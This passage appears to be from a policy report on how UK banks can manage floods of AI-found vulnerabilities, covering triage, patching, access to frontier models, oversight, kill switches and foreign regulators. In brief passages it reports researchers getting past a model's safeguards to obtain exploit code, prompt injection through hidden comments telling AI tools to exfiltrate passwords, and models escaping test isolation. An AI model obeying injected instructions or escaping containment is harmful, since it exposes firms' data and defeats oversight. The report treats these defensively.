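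The staff don't have to be exact, either. They can treat up to 205 doubtful cases as urgent before they run out of capacity, so when they are unsure they should err on the side of fixing. Dismissing a dangerous flaw is a worse mistake. If they wrongly dismiss one in ten, more than 50 will be in the backlog after 12 weeks, with nobody treating them as urgent.

Triaging 900 findings a week at half an hour each takes 450 hours, or about 12 full-time staff, compared with four when there were 300. These staff have to know the bank's systems well enough to tell a theoretical weakness from one an attacker could use. They also can't rely on a model's severity ratings alone, given how often human checkers disagreed with Mythos Preview's.

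A firm can sort flaws more quickly with a fixed set of questions. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC suggests Stakeholder Specific Vulnerability Categorisation (SSVC), a decision tree that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed. To use it, an organisation that installs patches works out whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much harm would follow. The answers lead to one of four decisions: do nothing for now, patch at the next scheduled time, patch sooner than that, or patch immediately.

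SSVC takes account of where a flaw is, unlike a general severity score, which stays the same everywhere. Staff can find much of the information they need to answer SSVC's questions in an up-to-date inventory. The FCA lists similar factors, including what an attacker would need to do first, which other controls could hinder an attack, and which business services it would harm.

A serious weakness in all of this is that attackers can chain minor flaws together. Firms told the FCA that frontier models could combine several lower-rated flaws into a new way in. In the bill-payment app, for instance, the login page might respond differently to real and invented usernames, which lets an outsider compile a list of customers. Password-reset codes might have only four digits, and the app might not limit how many a person can try. A reviewer looking at each flaw separately could reasonably give it a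 low priority, but someone who combined them could pick a customer, ask for a reset and try all 10,000 codes.

Chaining also makes a large backlog more dangerous than its size suggests. A backlog of 600 flaws contains about 180,000 possible pairs, while one of 7,800 contains about 30 million. If one pair in a million gave an attacker a usable route, the smaller backlog would probably contain none and the larger one about 30. Real flaws don't combine at random, and most pairs are harmless because the affected systems never communicate. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the backlog, so a bank can't leave thousands of flaws rated minor open indefinitely and rely on triage to keep it safe.

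Several firms told the FCA that they now give more weight to the damage a whole attack path could do than to each flaw's own rating. This can make the work easier, because fixing one flaw is often enough to block the path. In the app, engineers could limit customers to five attempts at a code, which might take an afternoon, and fix the other two flaws later.

The bank can also shrink the backlog by looking for common causes, as the NCSC advises. Suppose 600 of the 900 weekly findings come from faulty components that appear in many places, so that one fix removes five findings on average. Those 600 need 120 fixes and the other 300 need one each, which makes 420 fixes a week instead of 900. The backlog after 12 weeks is 2,040 fixes. Clearing it would take about eight weeks, which is still too long but much less than 31, and the bank would need no extra staff.

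### Testing and approval

Testing is slowest on a bank's old systems, and UK Finance warns that shorter deadlines could also bring "change fatigue".

Automated tests help most, particularly if they also cover the systems connected to the one being patched. A bank can learn more in an hour by replaying yesterday's payments through a patched copy of its payment server than a tester could in a day of clicking through screens. Building those tests takes months, so a bank that waits for the patches to arrive will start too late. Until the tests are ready, it can test according to risk, running full checks on the account ledger and only a few on the staff canteen's booking page.

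A tested patch may wait longer for approval than it took to test. Change committees meet on fixed days so that someone notices when two teams plan to alter the same system on the same night, but this suited a time when a flaw could wait a fortnight. CMORG advises firms to agree emergency approval routes in advance. It also wants their risk appetite statements, which set out how much risk a board will accept, to support quick repairs explicitly and to address the trade-off with keeping services running. The NCSC likewise told organisations to make sure their risk appetite allowed for frequent updates and some disruption.

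A board could decide in advance that the head of technology may shut the payment app for up to four hours, without asking anyone, to fix a flaw that criminals are exploiting. That would fit within an impact tolerance of 24 hours. Without such a decision, an engineer who finds the flaw at midnight has to choose between waking the directors and leaving it open until morning, and may well be more afraid of causing an outage than of an attack that might not come. Customers will be annoyed if they can't pay a bill at two in the morning, but the bank can tell them why and when the app will be back.

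### Installing, checking and undoing

The NCSC's May advice on the "patch wave", which Paganini quotes, favours "update by default", with exceptions for safety-critical systems. Under that policy, staff install each patch unless someone has a reason to stop it, so they spend their time on the exceptions instead of approving every routine update. An organisation that can't update everything should first update the systems outsiders can reach, then its critical security systems. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, especially on an internet-facing system, the organisation should install the patch immediately.

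Installing a patch is slow when the machine has to restart and the bank can spare it only early on a Sunday. Hot patching avoids much of that wait by loading the new code into the running program's memory and redirecting calls from the faulty part to the replacement. It works best for small corrections. If a patch changes how a program stores its data, the program usually has to restart. Microsoft's hot patches for Windows also still need a planned restart about every three months.

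Installing a patch in stages limits the damage if it is faulty. A bank with 10,000 machines might update 100, wait an hour, update another 1,000 and then do the rest. If the patch crashes every machine in the first group, staff have only 100 to repair by hand. CrowdStrike didn't stage the release of its faulty file in July 2024. Installing in stages takes a few hours longer, which is usually worthwhile, but it won't catch a fault that appears only at the end of the month, when the bank pays interest.

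The firm then has to check that the fix worked. NCSC New Zealand, the country's cyber security agency, says in *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* that organisations should verify every fix, and every measure they use in place of one. A machine can report that a patch is installed but keep running the old code until it restarts. The patch itself may also fail to remove the whole flaw. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, a library used in a huge number of business programs, fixed a flaw that let attackers take over servers. The first fix was incomplete, and they released three further versions before the end of the month. A firm that installed only the first would have stayed exposed. The surest check is to try the original exploit again on the patched system, which a firm can automate.

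Undoing a change, or rolling it back, is quick if the old version is still available and the data hasn't changed. It is slow if, for example, the new version has saved six hours of payments in a format the old one can't read. Rolling back a security patch also reopens the flaw, so the bank needs another way to block attackers in the meantime.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, got several of these steps wrong on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers, and nobody had noticed. When the market opened, the eighth server ran obsolete code and began sending millions of unwanted orders. The staff couldn't tell what was wrong, so they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then ran the obsolete code too. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight wasn't installing a security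 patch, but a bank rushing to install one could make the same mistakes. Checking that all eight servers matched would have taken minutes, and rehearsing a rollback might have shown the staff that it would spread the fault.

### From weeks to days

CMORG published its guidance on frontier AI in early June, within three weeks of the joint statement. According to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026), CMORG thinks firms may have to fix flaws in days, and in some cases hours, instead of weeks. It advises them to put more emphasis on installing patches quickly, while weighing this against effects such as lost service. It expects to revise the guidance as the models develop.

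An invented patch for an internet-facing server shows how a firm might do this.

| Step | Before | After | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the affected machines | 2 days | 1 hour | Up-to-date inventory |
| Decide how urgent it is | 3 days | 4 hours | Fixed questions and a named owner |
| Test the patch | 4 days | 1 day | Automated tests |
| Wait for approval | 7 days | 1 hour | Emergency route agreed in advance |
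| Install it | 4 days | 1 day | Automatic installation in stages |
| Check that it worked | 1 day | 2 hours | Automatic re-scan |
| **Total** | **21 days** | **56 hours** | |

Cutting delays in approval saves the most time, almost seven days, without anyone having to work faster. CMORG's guidance calls this kind of delay "organisational latency" and advises firms to align the work of the people who fix vulnerabilities, respond to incidents and approve changes. In many firms these are separate teams with separate queues, so a patch can spend days moving between them.

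A firm can realistically aim to fix a flaw in a web server within a few days. That is much harder with a 30-year-old ledger that has no automated tests. CMORG tells firms to choose their own targets according to risk, and to report how exposed they are as well as how much they have fixed. Reporting both is wise because a team under pressure to lower its average repair time can do so by closing hundreds of trivial flaws. A board would learn more from the age of the oldest dangerous flaw still open.

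Firms also have to coordinate their patching with one another, because a patch can break a bank's connection to a supplier as easily as a connection between its own systems. CMORG therefore wants firms to plan for large-scale, coordinated patching across connected systems. The FCA suggests asking important suppliers how they are preparing for more patches. Some firms had already begun asking suppliers how they check findings, when they tell customers, and whether they can fix flaws quickly.

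### Exposure management

In their voluntary practices on AI and cyber risk of 19 November 2026, the regulators encourage firms to move from periodic patching to exposure management, which means continuously tracking and reducing every weakness an attacker could use. They want firms to start with systems that face the outside world and work inwards. The NCSC recommended the same order in May, with the edge of the network first, then cloud services, then machines on an organisation's own premises.

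Patching fixes faults in software, but an attacker can get in without one. A programmer might leave an access key in a public file, or a contractor's account might stay open a year after the contract ended. Suppliers don't issue patches for these mistakes, and a scanner that only compares software versions with a list of known flaws won't find them. The attackers the NCSC described in November were using weaknesses of this kind, so a bank that met every patching target but ignored its old keys could still have been exposed.

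Continuous tracking produces findings every day instead of once a quarter, so a firm that adopts it without improving triage will just get a longer queue. But many exposures are quick to remove. For example, closing an old account takes a few minutes and rarely needs a week of testing.

The regulators also expect boards to seek assurance that controls are well designed and will work during an incident. For patching, directors could ask for a timed drill, which would be better evidence than a written procedure. The security team would pick a harmless update, treat it as an emergency and record how long each step took.

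In the Bank and FCA survey, whose results the Bank announced in November, 64% of respondents said managers were paying more attention to patching. Financial News doesn't report the number of respondents or when they answered, so the 64% could reflect a few dozen large banks or a broad sample that includes small advisers. If it mainly reflects large banks, it may leave out the firms most in need of attention. The FCA's September review also suggests that firms lacked capacity more than attention, since those it covered already knew they had too many findings and were struggling to act on them.

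### When no patch exists

Sometimes a firm can't patch a flaw. Attackers may be using it before the product's maker has written a fix (a "zero-day"), the maker may have stopped supporting the product, or the patch may break something the firm can't do without. In these cases, CMORG recommends compensating controls, which make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, from Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, names two: dividing the network so that an intruder can't move freely, and restricting access.

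The mid-sized insurer described earlier, with its unsupported policy database, could do both. It could put the database in its own section of the network, which would accept connections only from the claims system and one back-up server. It could limit direct access to two administrators, who would use separate computers with no email or web browsing. The NCSC recommends such machines for higher-risk environments because a computer that never opens attachments is harder to take over. The insurer could also block the database from connecting to the internet, so a thief who reached the records would need another way to get them out.

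These measures close most routes to the database, but an intruder who takes over the claims system can still send it the kinds of request that the claims system is allowed to send. Isolation also tends to weaken over time. For example, an engineer might open a temporary connection for an urgent report, and it is still open a year later. Each compensating control should therefore have an owner and an expiry date, and the insurer should test it in the same way as a patch.

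Firms can also remove a system from the internet or switch it off. In the Risky Business podcast *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, the NCSC's technology chief argues that faster patching will help organisations only up to a point, and that they will need fewer internet-facing systems and better-designed networks. This is a strong argument because a patch removes one known flaw, while taking a system offline also keeps outside attackers away from flaws nobody has found yet. It also leaves fewer flaws to fix. If 100 of the invented bank's 900 weekly findings come from a customer portal that hardly anyone uses, the bank can retire the portal instead of writing those fixes. But some customers usually still use such a portal, and they may be the ones who find the new app hardest to use.

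The lasting fix for an unsupported system is to replace it, which New Zealand's agency lists as a short-term task. That is reasonable for an old office firewall, which a firm can swap over a weekend, but not for a bank's central ledger, where rushing could cause a failure like TSB's in 2018. The bank would do better to isolate the ledger now and pay for a replacement over several years, as long as the directors don't treat isolation as a reason to cancel it.

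New systems will also have flaws, but their makers can prevent some kinds altogether. The NCSC wants technology companies to use memory safety, meaning programming languages and hardware that stop a program from reading or overwriting memory it shouldn't access. One example is CHERI, a chip design developed by the University of Cambridge and the American research institute SRI International. Such designs can't help with a missing check like the one in the bill-payment app, because there the program does what its programmers told it to do. They could spare banks many other patches, but only after suppliers have rebuilt their products. A bank choosing a new system in 2026 can at least ask suppliers whether they have begun.

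## Can firms use the same AI models for defence?

A bank can use a frontier model to search its own software for flaws, write patches and watch for intruders. But in the spring of 2026, most British banks couldn't get the best-known model for this work, Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had limited access to defenders it selected. In June the US government added its own controls on that model's successor.

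### Who got access, and when

About 50 organisations were the first to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. They used Mythos Preview to scan their own code and shared what they learned. British banks soon asked to join. *UK banks seek access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (O'Donoghue, 2026) names Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest among them. On 16 April Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said British financial institutions would get the model "in the next week", according to *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (Bloomberg, 2026). Six weeks later, Bailey said British banks still didn't have it.

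In the week after Bailey's remarks, OpenAI gave nine large British banks access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for finding security weaknesses, according to FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool*. The nine included Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide. NatWest and Santander already had access under earlier agreements. DIGIT reports that AISI found "a similar level of performance" from this model and Mythos in simulated tasks.

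On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, gives 150 as the new total, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) makes clear that these were additions. Anthropic named power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware as examples of newly covered industries, but didn't mention banking.

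By 14 July only a very small number of banks in Britain had Mythos, according to Harriet Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank and a government-appointed "AI champion" (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). She said most of those were the British operations of American lenders. A week earlier, the head of one of Britain's largest banks had said that the big British lenders had no date for getting it. Anthropic said it had begun to offer the newer Mythos 5 outside the United States.

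### The American export controls of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but it blocked many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 blocked fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing members could use it.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time (10:21pm in London) and gave no details of the security concern.

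The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when given the same work, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a reason to play down the Amazon report, because it wanted its product back on sale. But it named the models it had tested, and Amazon and the US government could have repeated the tests.

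Britain had little influence over the outcome. Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, reports that White House officials saw "zero chance" of a British exemption. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). The US government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 went first to a set of American organisations while Anthropic continued to discuss wider access with the government, so the end of the controls didn't give British banks access to it.

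The law firm CMS, citing Reuters, attributes British banks' lack of access to Mythos to American restrictions. The June order can't be the whole explanation, because it came more than nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and didn't apply to that model. No public account explains why the banks didn't get the access that White promised in April.

### Should access be restricted?

The main argument for restriction is that attackers and defenders ask a model for the same things. A bank's tester and a thief might both ask it to find the flaws in a payment server and show how to exploit them. Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each request, and Anthropic set them to block even ambiguous requests, such as finding vulnerabilities. Blocked requests go to an older model. This makes the public version safer but also less useful to a bank's security team. If Anthropic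 gives a less restricted version only to organisations it has checked, they can do this work without the company also helping criminals.

Restricting access also gives defenders time. On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Meanwhile, banks outside Glasswing still benefit from it, because they receive the patches when members fix browsers and operating systems. OpenAI limited access to its model too. George Osborne, the former chancellor who now works for the company, said such tools should be "in the hands of the right people", according to Retail Banker International.

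But each new user makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of letting a criminal use its access, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200, and almost 100% with 10,000. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need such tools, so it can't rely on a short list of trusted users for long.

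One argument against restricting access is that banks write some of their own software, and Glasswing's technology companies won't find a flaw in, for example, a British bank's payment app because they don't have its code. JPMorganChase could search its own code with Mythos from April, but Lloyds couldn't. Rees called this a wake-up call and said Britain needed its own AI models and infrastructure, adding that "we don't have two years here". In his Mansion House speech on 14 July, Bailey asked the US for more cooperation, arguing that "no country can seal itself off" when financial systems cross borders. American banks also have an interest in this cooperation because they exchange payments with British banks.

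The large British banks were probably less far behind than the dispute over Mythos suggests. They went about eight weeks without it, and then nine of them had an OpenAI model that AISI rated at about the same level. The delay still mattered, because American banks could start on their backlogs during those weeks. But the lasting gap was between the big banks and the thousands of smaller firms that the joint statement also addressed, few of which were likely to get into either company's programme.

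### What a harness does

A bank that gets access to a model still needs a harness, which is the set of tools, workflows, controls and checks that let the model do a job. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 September, says access to a powerful model "does not automatically create an effective cyber defence capability". A harness for the bill-payment app might have these parts.

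| Part | What it could do for the payment app |
|---|---|
| Context | Gives the model the app's source code and the rule that customers may pay only from their own accounts |
| Specialised agents | Has one copy of the model look for missing permission checks while others look for other kinds of flaw |
| Test environment | Lets the model run a copy of the app with invented customers |
| Validation | Has a second agent try to pay a bill from someone else's account |
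| Routing | Sends the confirmed flaw to the payments team, with steps to reproduce it |
| Human review | Has an engineer decide how urgent the flaw is and approve the patch |
| Controls | Keeps the model away from live accounts and records everything it does |

The faulty app runs without errors, so a model can identify the missing check as a flaw only if it has been told, or can infer, who is supposed to pay from which account.

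Banks can buy a harness, build one or assemble it from open-source parts, including some from the card company Visa. The Bank of England doesn't think any of these approaches is complete yet. An AI company's own harness tends to suit its model well but may be hard to adapt to a bank's systems, and staff may not be able to see how it reached a finding. A bank that builds its own harness has more control but also more maintenance work.

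The Bank also describes an orchestration layer, software that sends each task to a suitable model or tool. It could use one model to find flaws and another to check them, and would make either model easier to replace when a better one appeared.

The article draws on discussions in the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, which the Bank launched in July 2026 so that firms could compare experiences of using frontier AI for defence. According to the Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026), members are systemically important deposit takers and FMIs from UK-headquartered groups, together with the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC. Firms in a small group can speak more freely about their own weaknesses. But the membership rule seems to exclude the British arms of American banks, which according to Rees had most of the country's Mythos access in July. Insurers and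 small firms have to rely on the articles the Bank publishes, which set no new supervisory expectations.

### What firms told the FCA

The FCA's review of how firms use frontier AI came out on the same day as the Bank's article. It complements the article because it is mainly for small and medium-sized firms. The review groups what firms reported into five themes.

- Models are finding flaws faster than firms can respond to them.
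- The technology tests the whole organisation. Some firms called it a stress test, because a flood of findings soon shows whether anyone owns a system or has time to repair it.
- The harness matters more than the choice of model. Without enough context and checking, firms got many findings that were technically possible but hard to confirm or act on.
- Basic security has become more important. Models are exposing poor control of access and incomplete records of which systems depend on which.
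- People still have to make the decisions. Firms rely on specialists to confirm findings, set priorities and weigh the risks.

All five themes are based on what firms told the FCA, which doesn't say how many of the firms used Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber or an ordinary public model.

The third theme needs the most caution. The Bank similarly wrote that the benefits may depend on the harness as much as on the model, but this may not be independent support, because the FCA attends the Bank's forum and may have heard from some of the same firms. Firms that couldn't get the best model also had little basis for judging how much difference it would make. Mythos found far more Firefox flaws for Mozilla than an earlier Claude model had, which suggests that a better model can make a large difference, although Mozilla's harness may also have improved. A bank probably needs a decent model before improving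 the harness helps it more than improving the model.

### False alarms and results that differ between runs

False alarms are a problem even for an accurate model, because most code has no flaws. Suppose a bank's app has 10,000 sections of code, of which 50 contain a flaw. In one run, a model has a 60% chance of spotting each flaw and a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each sound section. On average, it would report 30 real flaws and 199 false alarms, so most of the findings engineers investigate would be false.

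The model may also produce a different list if the bank runs it again on the same code, because models generate text with some randomness. The Bank of England mentions harnesses that compare several runs. The two simple ways to combine three runs have opposite effects.

| Findings the bank keeps | Real flaws | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| From a single run | 30 | 199 |
| In any of three runs | 47 | 585 |
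| In at least two of three runs | 32 | 12 |

If the bank keeps every finding, it catches nearly all the flaws but has almost 600 false alarms to check. If it keeps only findings that appear at least twice, it has hardly any false alarms but misses 18 flaws. The best approach is probably to keep every finding and have the harness test each one automatically on a copy of the app, so that engineers see only those that work. This suits flaws that are easy to demonstrate, like the missing check, better than others, such as a flaw that appears only when two payments arrive in the same millisecond.

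The table assumes that the runs are independent. But a model may misread the same code in the same way every time, in which case repeated runs won't catch the mistake. A different model is a better second check, which is another reason to have an orchestration layer.

Variation between runs also makes it harder to prove that an app is safe. A clean scan may mean that the app has no flaws or that the model missed them in that run. A bank that reports "no serious findings" to its board should say how many runs it made.

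### Human oversight and kill switches

A human reviewer helps only if they check the AI's work carefully. People tend to trust a machine that is usually right, which is known as automation bias. In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues gave people a simulated flying task, and gave some of them an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it, because they missed problems it didn't flag. They also followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

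A bank's security staff could fall into the same habit. An engineer with 200 proposed patches to review in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the first 500 were fine, the engineer may well approve the next one without reading it, and the bank will still record that a person checked it. The bank could measure the problem by adding a few patches it knows are faulty and counting how many the staff approve.

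Officials also had doubts about this kind of oversight. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board thought keeping overall accountability was more important than involving a person in each decision. This fits the British rules, which hold a senior manager responsible for a bank's technology whether a person or an AI system approved a change. But a manager can be accountable for a system without being able to stop it in time, so there must also be some means of controlling it.

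A kill switch stops an automated system at once. The regulators' voluntary practices of November 2026 cover human oversight and kill switches, with the switches modelled on those used in trading. Firms that trade by algorithm in Britain must already be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. The main attraction is that staff can do this before they know what has gone wrong. In 2012, Knight Capital's staff spent 45 minutes trying to diagnose a fault while the losses grew. The Bank had been looking at switches in trading since at least early July, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026) reports that Bailey was calling for an AI kill switch by the end of September.

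An off switch for defensive AI is harder to design than one for trading. A trading firm that cancels its orders may lose money but is usually safer. If a bank switches off the AI that is blocking an attack, the attacker may get through. The bank therefore needs an older, simpler defence to fall back on, and staff who still know how to use it. The switch should also work from outside the model, by cancelling its passwords and closing its network connections, so that it works even if the model fails to respond to an instruction to stop.

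Limits set in advance also help. Suppose a defensive tool mistakes a routine update for an attack and disconnects one machine a second. If staff take ten minutes to notice and press the switch, 600 machines will be offline. A rule that the tool may disconnect no more than 20 machines without a person's approval would stop it after 20 seconds. A bank could let the tool take easily reversed actions on its own, such as disconnecting a laptop, but require approval before it acts on the payment server.

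### How much of the network should the model see?

Giving a model more information helps it find more real flaws, but also gives an attacker more to steal or misuse. If a harness can read all of a bank's source code and a list of its systems and their known weaknesses, an attacker who gained access to it could use it to plan a break-in. The Bank therefore suggests that firms decide which code, systems and kinds of data are in scope and which are off limits.

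Data may also leave the bank. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. That is a reasonable precaution against misuse, but it means a supplier holds the bank's code during that time.

An attacker might also control the model through what it reads, because models don't always distinguish text they should examine from instructions they should follow. Someone could use a comment hidden in an open-source library to tell AI tools to ignore the file, or to send any passwords they find to an outside address. The instruction to send passwords does no harm if the harness gives the model no internet connection and no real passwords.

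For these reasons, firms are mostly trying the models in isolated test environments. The Bank says that putting them directly into the production networks that run live services is generally considered riskier, particularly when someone has removed the model's safeguards. It distinguishes between reading a copy of live code and acting on a live system. A model reading a copy can find the missing check without putting any customer's money at risk.

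Isolation can also fail, as it did when AI companies' models got into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026. Those companies had more experience of running such models than any bank. A bank should check that its test environment is securely isolated before it runs a model with hacking skills there.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

The June order showed how suddenly a firm can lose a model. A British bank that had built its defences around Fable 5 on 10 June would have lost access on 12 June and regained it on 1 July, through no fault of its own. The headline on Koopman's article mentions "kill switch" fears, presumably that Washington could turn off technology other countries rely on.

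An orchestration layer helps because it lets the bank send its work to another company's model. The bank still has to test the replacement, which may need different instructions and make different mistakes. If both suppliers are American, one US government order could affect both.

Rees suggested building relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China. Using a Chinese supplier would reduce Britain's dependence on the US, but banks would have to consider who could see their code. Running an open-weight model on a bank's own servers would keep the code in-house, and no government could switch the model off remotely. But it would probably be some months behind the best closed models, and the bank would have to maintain it.

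Rohit Dhawan, the head of AI at Lloyds and the government's other AI champion, said Britain could designate AI companies as critical third parties. Designation would let regulators see how the companies manage their systems, but it wouldn't override an American export control.

British authorities depend on the same companies for evidence. In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). AISI still had access to some frontier models, and tested OpenAI's in November. But if more companies bypassed AISI, regulators would know less about the tools that banks and criminals were using.

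### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Anthropic hopes that AI will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage. Defenders have the source code, which attackers often lack, and they can search a program for flaws before releasing it. They can fix a flaw once for millions of users. Models can help write the patches and rewrite old programs in safer languages.

In the example of the app with 50 flaws, suppose an attacker has the same model as the bank and, unusually, the same code. If the bank has done nothing, one run by the attacker finds about 30 flaws. If the bank has made three runs and fixed all 47 flaws it found, the attacker finds about two. If it has fixed only half of them, the attacker finds about 16. Using the model first helps the bank, but it loses much of that advantage if it can't finish the repairs.

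That is the strongest argument that attackers will gain more, at least for now. Anthropic agrees that the bottleneck is checking, disclosing and patching flaws. A later model may also find flaws that today's models miss, so defenders have to repeat the search with each new model.

Open-weight models limit how long the defenders' head start can last. If open-weight models stayed four to eight months behind the best closed ones, as the FPC's evidence suggested, they would match Mythos Preview between August and December 2026. The British banks that got GPT-5.5 Cyber in early June would then have two to six months to use it before criminals had a similar model whose safeguards they could remove. In that time, a bank could search its most important code but not replace an old ledger.

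Attackers also moved sooner than some officials expected. According to *Policy Pulse*, NCSC head Richard Horne forecast in June that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old systems at scale by 2028. By November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, though not yet on the scale Horne described.

The balance will probably differ from firm to firm. A large bank with good records, a working harness and enough engineers can gain an advantage over attackers, particularly since the models are still poor at avoiding detection. A small adviser that keeps everything with a competent cloud company will get many of the benefits without running a model, because the cloud company finds and fixes the flaws. A firm that runs its own old server and has nobody to repair it is in the most danger. Access to Mythos would show that firm more flaws than it could fix, and an attacker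 with a free model might need only one of them to break in.

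## How have authorities outside Britain responded?

Like the British authorities, most foreign financial authorities warned firms about frontier AI and relied on existing rules. The main exception was the European Central Bank (ECB), which gave large banks a deadline for submitting a plan. The US government put more effort into defending its own networks and getting early access to new models.

### The United States

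On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest American banks to a private meeting at the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting and said Bessent wanted to make sure the bankers were aware of the risks.

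The officials didn't publish what they told the banks, so it isn't clear whether they asked for anything specific. A small bank running the same software had to learn of the meeting from news reports two days later. The British authorities took more than five weeks longer to issue their warning, but they gave every regulated firm the same text at the same time.

Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back Mythos's public release "until our officials have figured everything out". This suggests Anthropic was asked to wait, but *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, attributes the decision to Anthropic's own test results.

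In its spring report, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave the familiar advice that banks with prompt patching and multifactor authentication (a second check besides the password) would cope better with AI-enabled attacks, according to Orrick (2026). It and two other regulators had also recently rewritten their guidance on how banks manage the risks of their models, but left out generative AI. The guidance therefore doesn't cover how a bank should control a frontier model it uses to look for security flaws.

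In July the same three regulators promised to tell a bank within 72 hours if they discovered a material breach involving its confidential supervisory information, unless the law prevented it (Federal Reserve, 2026). Such a breach could help attackers because a supervisor's files can describe a bank's unfixed weaknesses.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cyber security, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It binds federal agencies, and its 30- and 60-day deadlines apply only to them. The order doesn't require private banks to do anything, but two of its measures could help them.

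Trump gave the US Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse, which has no equivalent in the British statement, is meant to coordinate who scans which software, check the flaws found, and help decide which patches should come first. If ten banks scan the same open-source library with similar models, the volunteers who maintain it could get ten reports of one flaw. A clearinghouse could send them a single checked report, which would ease the bottleneck in repairs.

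He also told the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as community banks, get security tools and, where appropriate, the most capable models. Most small British firms had no similar way to get such models.

The order creates a voluntary scheme for AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. Trump had postponed signing an earlier version in May after technology executives reportedly objected, and the final order was narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

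The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. But ten days later the US government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, so developers faced more compulsion than the order might lead readers to expect.

### The euro area

The ECB directly supervises about 110 of the euro area's largest banks. On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, wrote to their chief executives. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told each bank to assess the threat without delay and send its supervisors an action plan by 31 October. The plan had to set out concrete measures, the resources for them, who was responsible and when the work would be done.

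The British statement also covers most of what she asked banks to work on, including faster patching, supplier checks and replacing unsupported systems. She cited that statement and CMORG's June guidance. She didn't set patching times either, so the deadline applied only to the plan.

Like the British authorities, Buch relied on existing law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage their IT risks, test their defences and oversee their suppliers. Her letter doesn't add to that law, but a bank would be unwise to ignore a request with a deadline from the team that supervises it. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* called the letter the most direct response in European banking supervision so far.

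The deadline also lets the ECB compare the banks' plans. It promised to look for common weaknesses in them and share its conclusions with the banks. For example, it could notice if 40 banks planned to hire testers from the same three companies, which no single bank could see on its own.

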